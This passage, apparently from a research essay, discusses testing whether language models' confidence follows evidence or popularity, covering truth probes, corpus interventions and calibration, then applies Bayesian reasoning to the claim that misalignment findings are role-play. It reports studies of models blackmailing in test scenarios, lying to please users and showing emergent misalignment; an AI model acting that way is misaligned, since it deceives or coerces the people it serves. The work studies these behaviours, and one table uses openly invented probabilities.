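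Later work has explained some of these failures but has not solved the problem. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a truth signal can form in a very small network because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising them helps to predict the next words. That signal might also mark a misconception as true if careful authors share it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) studied 16 models and found that common probes do not give a reliable signal that transfers between settings. It also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false, which a probe that only separates true from false would miss.

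The results also depend on which layer researchers probe and what they test. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from the fourth layer onward, but up to the tenth layer they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between types of factual statement but failed to detect lies told to please the user, and that post-training widened this gap.

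*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to the question of popularity. Researchers trained models on text about different worlds, then tested them with a truth probe fitted to the original model. When they negated the claims, the probe's score fell for claims from a model's own world and rose for claims from the worlds it rejected, in all 12 cases they could test. The probe apparently scored whatever the new text asserted as true. Since that text was the models' only basis for judging the claims, the result cannot show whether repetition or evidence changed the score.

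*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that, for models that follow instructions, a probe cannot learn whether to track the correct answer or the prescribed one if the two always match in the training examples. The same problem arises when every true statement is also popular. Researchers should therefore train probes on both popular and unpopular truths, and on both popular and unpopular falsehoods, then test them on other subjects. Even then, a probe that tracks truth on settled questions might track something else on contested ones.

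### Changing the text or the evidence

Researchers can also change what a model learns or reads. These interventions hold different things constant, and their costs differ greatly.

| Intervention | What stays the same | A sign that confidence follows popularity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold published estimates from training | The arguments and data | The model's estimate changes a lot | Estimates and arguments often appear together |
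| Remove dependent sources | The underlying evidence | Confidence falls | Finding out who copied whom |
| Reverse the evidence in a prompt | The claim's popularity | Confidence moves only towards the popular view | The model may remember the real result |
| Score claims that are later resolved | The model and its training text | Confidence predicts no better than an expert poll | Few claims resolve, and slowly |

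Kauk suggests testing whether models' risk estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. Deleting whole documents would also delete their arguments, so changing only the figures would be better. For example, a developer could train one model on the original text and another on a copy in which every published risk estimate of 5% or 10% is changed to 30%. If the second model's estimate is higher than the first's and close to 30%, the second model is probably repeating the figures. A slightly higher estimate would be reasonable, because expert estimates are some evidence.

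A test that removes dependent sources needs a comparison, because any large deletion could affect a model. One copy of the corpus would lose 1,000 texts that repeat the same report, and another would lose 1,000 texts that offer separate evidence. If confidence follows the evidence, it should fall much more in the second case. Both kinds of training experiment are expensive, so researchers would probably have to run them on models much weaker than the best ones.

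A test that reverses the evidence is much easier to run. The researcher describes the same study to the model twice, once with its real result and once with the opposite one. If each result has a likelihood ratio of 4 in its own direction, like the glucose reading in the diabetes example, a model that starts at 30% should rise to 63% or fall to about 10%. If its confidence moves readily toward the result that agrees with the popular view but barely moves toward the other, popularity is probably affecting how it weighs evidence. The smaller shift could also be justified, because a surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study, so the description should settle basic questions about the study's quality.

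Scoring resolved claims is the only one of these tests that checks confidence against the truth. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected probabilities from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. The study also examines contamination, a danger in any such test because a model that learned the outcome in training can recall it instead of predicting it. Researchers should therefore use only questions that resolve after the training text ends. They should also record an expert poll or market price on the day the model answers, then check whether the model's confidence is more accurate than that forecast.

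Checking a model's confidence against outcomes requires many questions. Among 100 independent claims that a model gives a 70% probability, the share that prove true would typically differ from 70% by four or five points through chance alone. This test also can't directly settle a question such as what quantum mechanics means, although researchers can often derive smaller predictions whose outcomes can be checked.

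### Testing the claim that misalignment is role-playing

For example, these tests could be applied to the disputed claim, which CaML polled, that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models role-playing. CaML's definition of role-playing covered both misunderstanding the task and enacting a persona. These two explanations need to be separated because clearer instructions should remove a misunderstanding but might not remove a persona.

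To test the claim, researchers also need a fixed list of evidence and a definition of "most". They could list every published finding of misaligned behaviour up to a given date, draw 40 at random and call the claim true if more than 20 depend on cues in the setup. The alternative is that at least half come from tendencies that persist when the cues are removed. Such a tendency could be a goal or a habit that the model learned in training.

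In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide the most relevant evidence from model internals. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then had it assert beliefs those people held that are now known to be false. They compared it with a version showing emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful examples such as bad medical advice. They challenged each false statement and measured how far a truth probe's score had moved, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

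| Type of training | Stood by false statements | Movement of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking as a historical figure | 14% | +0.05 |
| Deeper training in a historical character | 62% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | +0.28 |

If emergent misalignment were shallow role-play, it should have looked like the top row, so the result counts somewhat against the claim. But deeper character training made the model just as unlikely to back down, which makes it harder to tell a role from a lasting tendency. The challenge was also a weak test of evidence because it was a statement that many experts disagreed, with no reasons given. A model that backed down may only have been deferring to opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Emergent misalignment is also only part of the evidence the claim is about.

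The next table combines this study with experiments described earlier. Its probabilities are invented to show the method, and other people would choose different ones.

| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment went deeper than simple role-play | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
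| Training on stories about AI changed choices in written scenarios but had no consistent effect in realistic tasks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 0.6 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.08, so a model that began at 50% should end at about 52%. With these figures, the observations nearly cancel, so they would not be enough to justify a stated confidence of 90% or 10%.

The bottom row combines two studies, by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI, into one observation because OpenAI used the same documents. Multiplying separate ratios would count the studies' shared features twice. Studies are linked in other ways too. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their challenge test from Slocum and colleagues, and they used Claude models to write the historical statements and grade the replies. News articles and essays about the blackmail tests add no evidence beyond the tests themselves. A corpus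 might contain thousands of texts on each side of this dispute that are based on a handful of experiments.

A better experiment would be to rewrite the 40 sampled tests without cues such as a fictional company or conveniently placed secrets, while keeping the same opportunity and incentive to misbehave. Suppose the misbehaviour then disappears in most of them, and this result has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so confidence in the claim should rise from 52% to 81%. If the misbehaviour mostly persists, confidence should fall to 21%. The result would not be conclusive, because rewriting a test might also hide the opportunity, and then even a model with a lasting tendency to misbehave would stop.

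An experimenter could give one copy of a model these results and another copy twenty new essays that assert the claim without new data, then ask each copy for its confidence in the claim and a forecast of how alignment researchers would vote. The essays might reasonably raise the forecast, but they should hardly affect confidence in the claim. The results should raise or lower confidence by about 30 points, depending on whether they support the claim. If the essays had the larger effect on confidence, the model would be following popularity.
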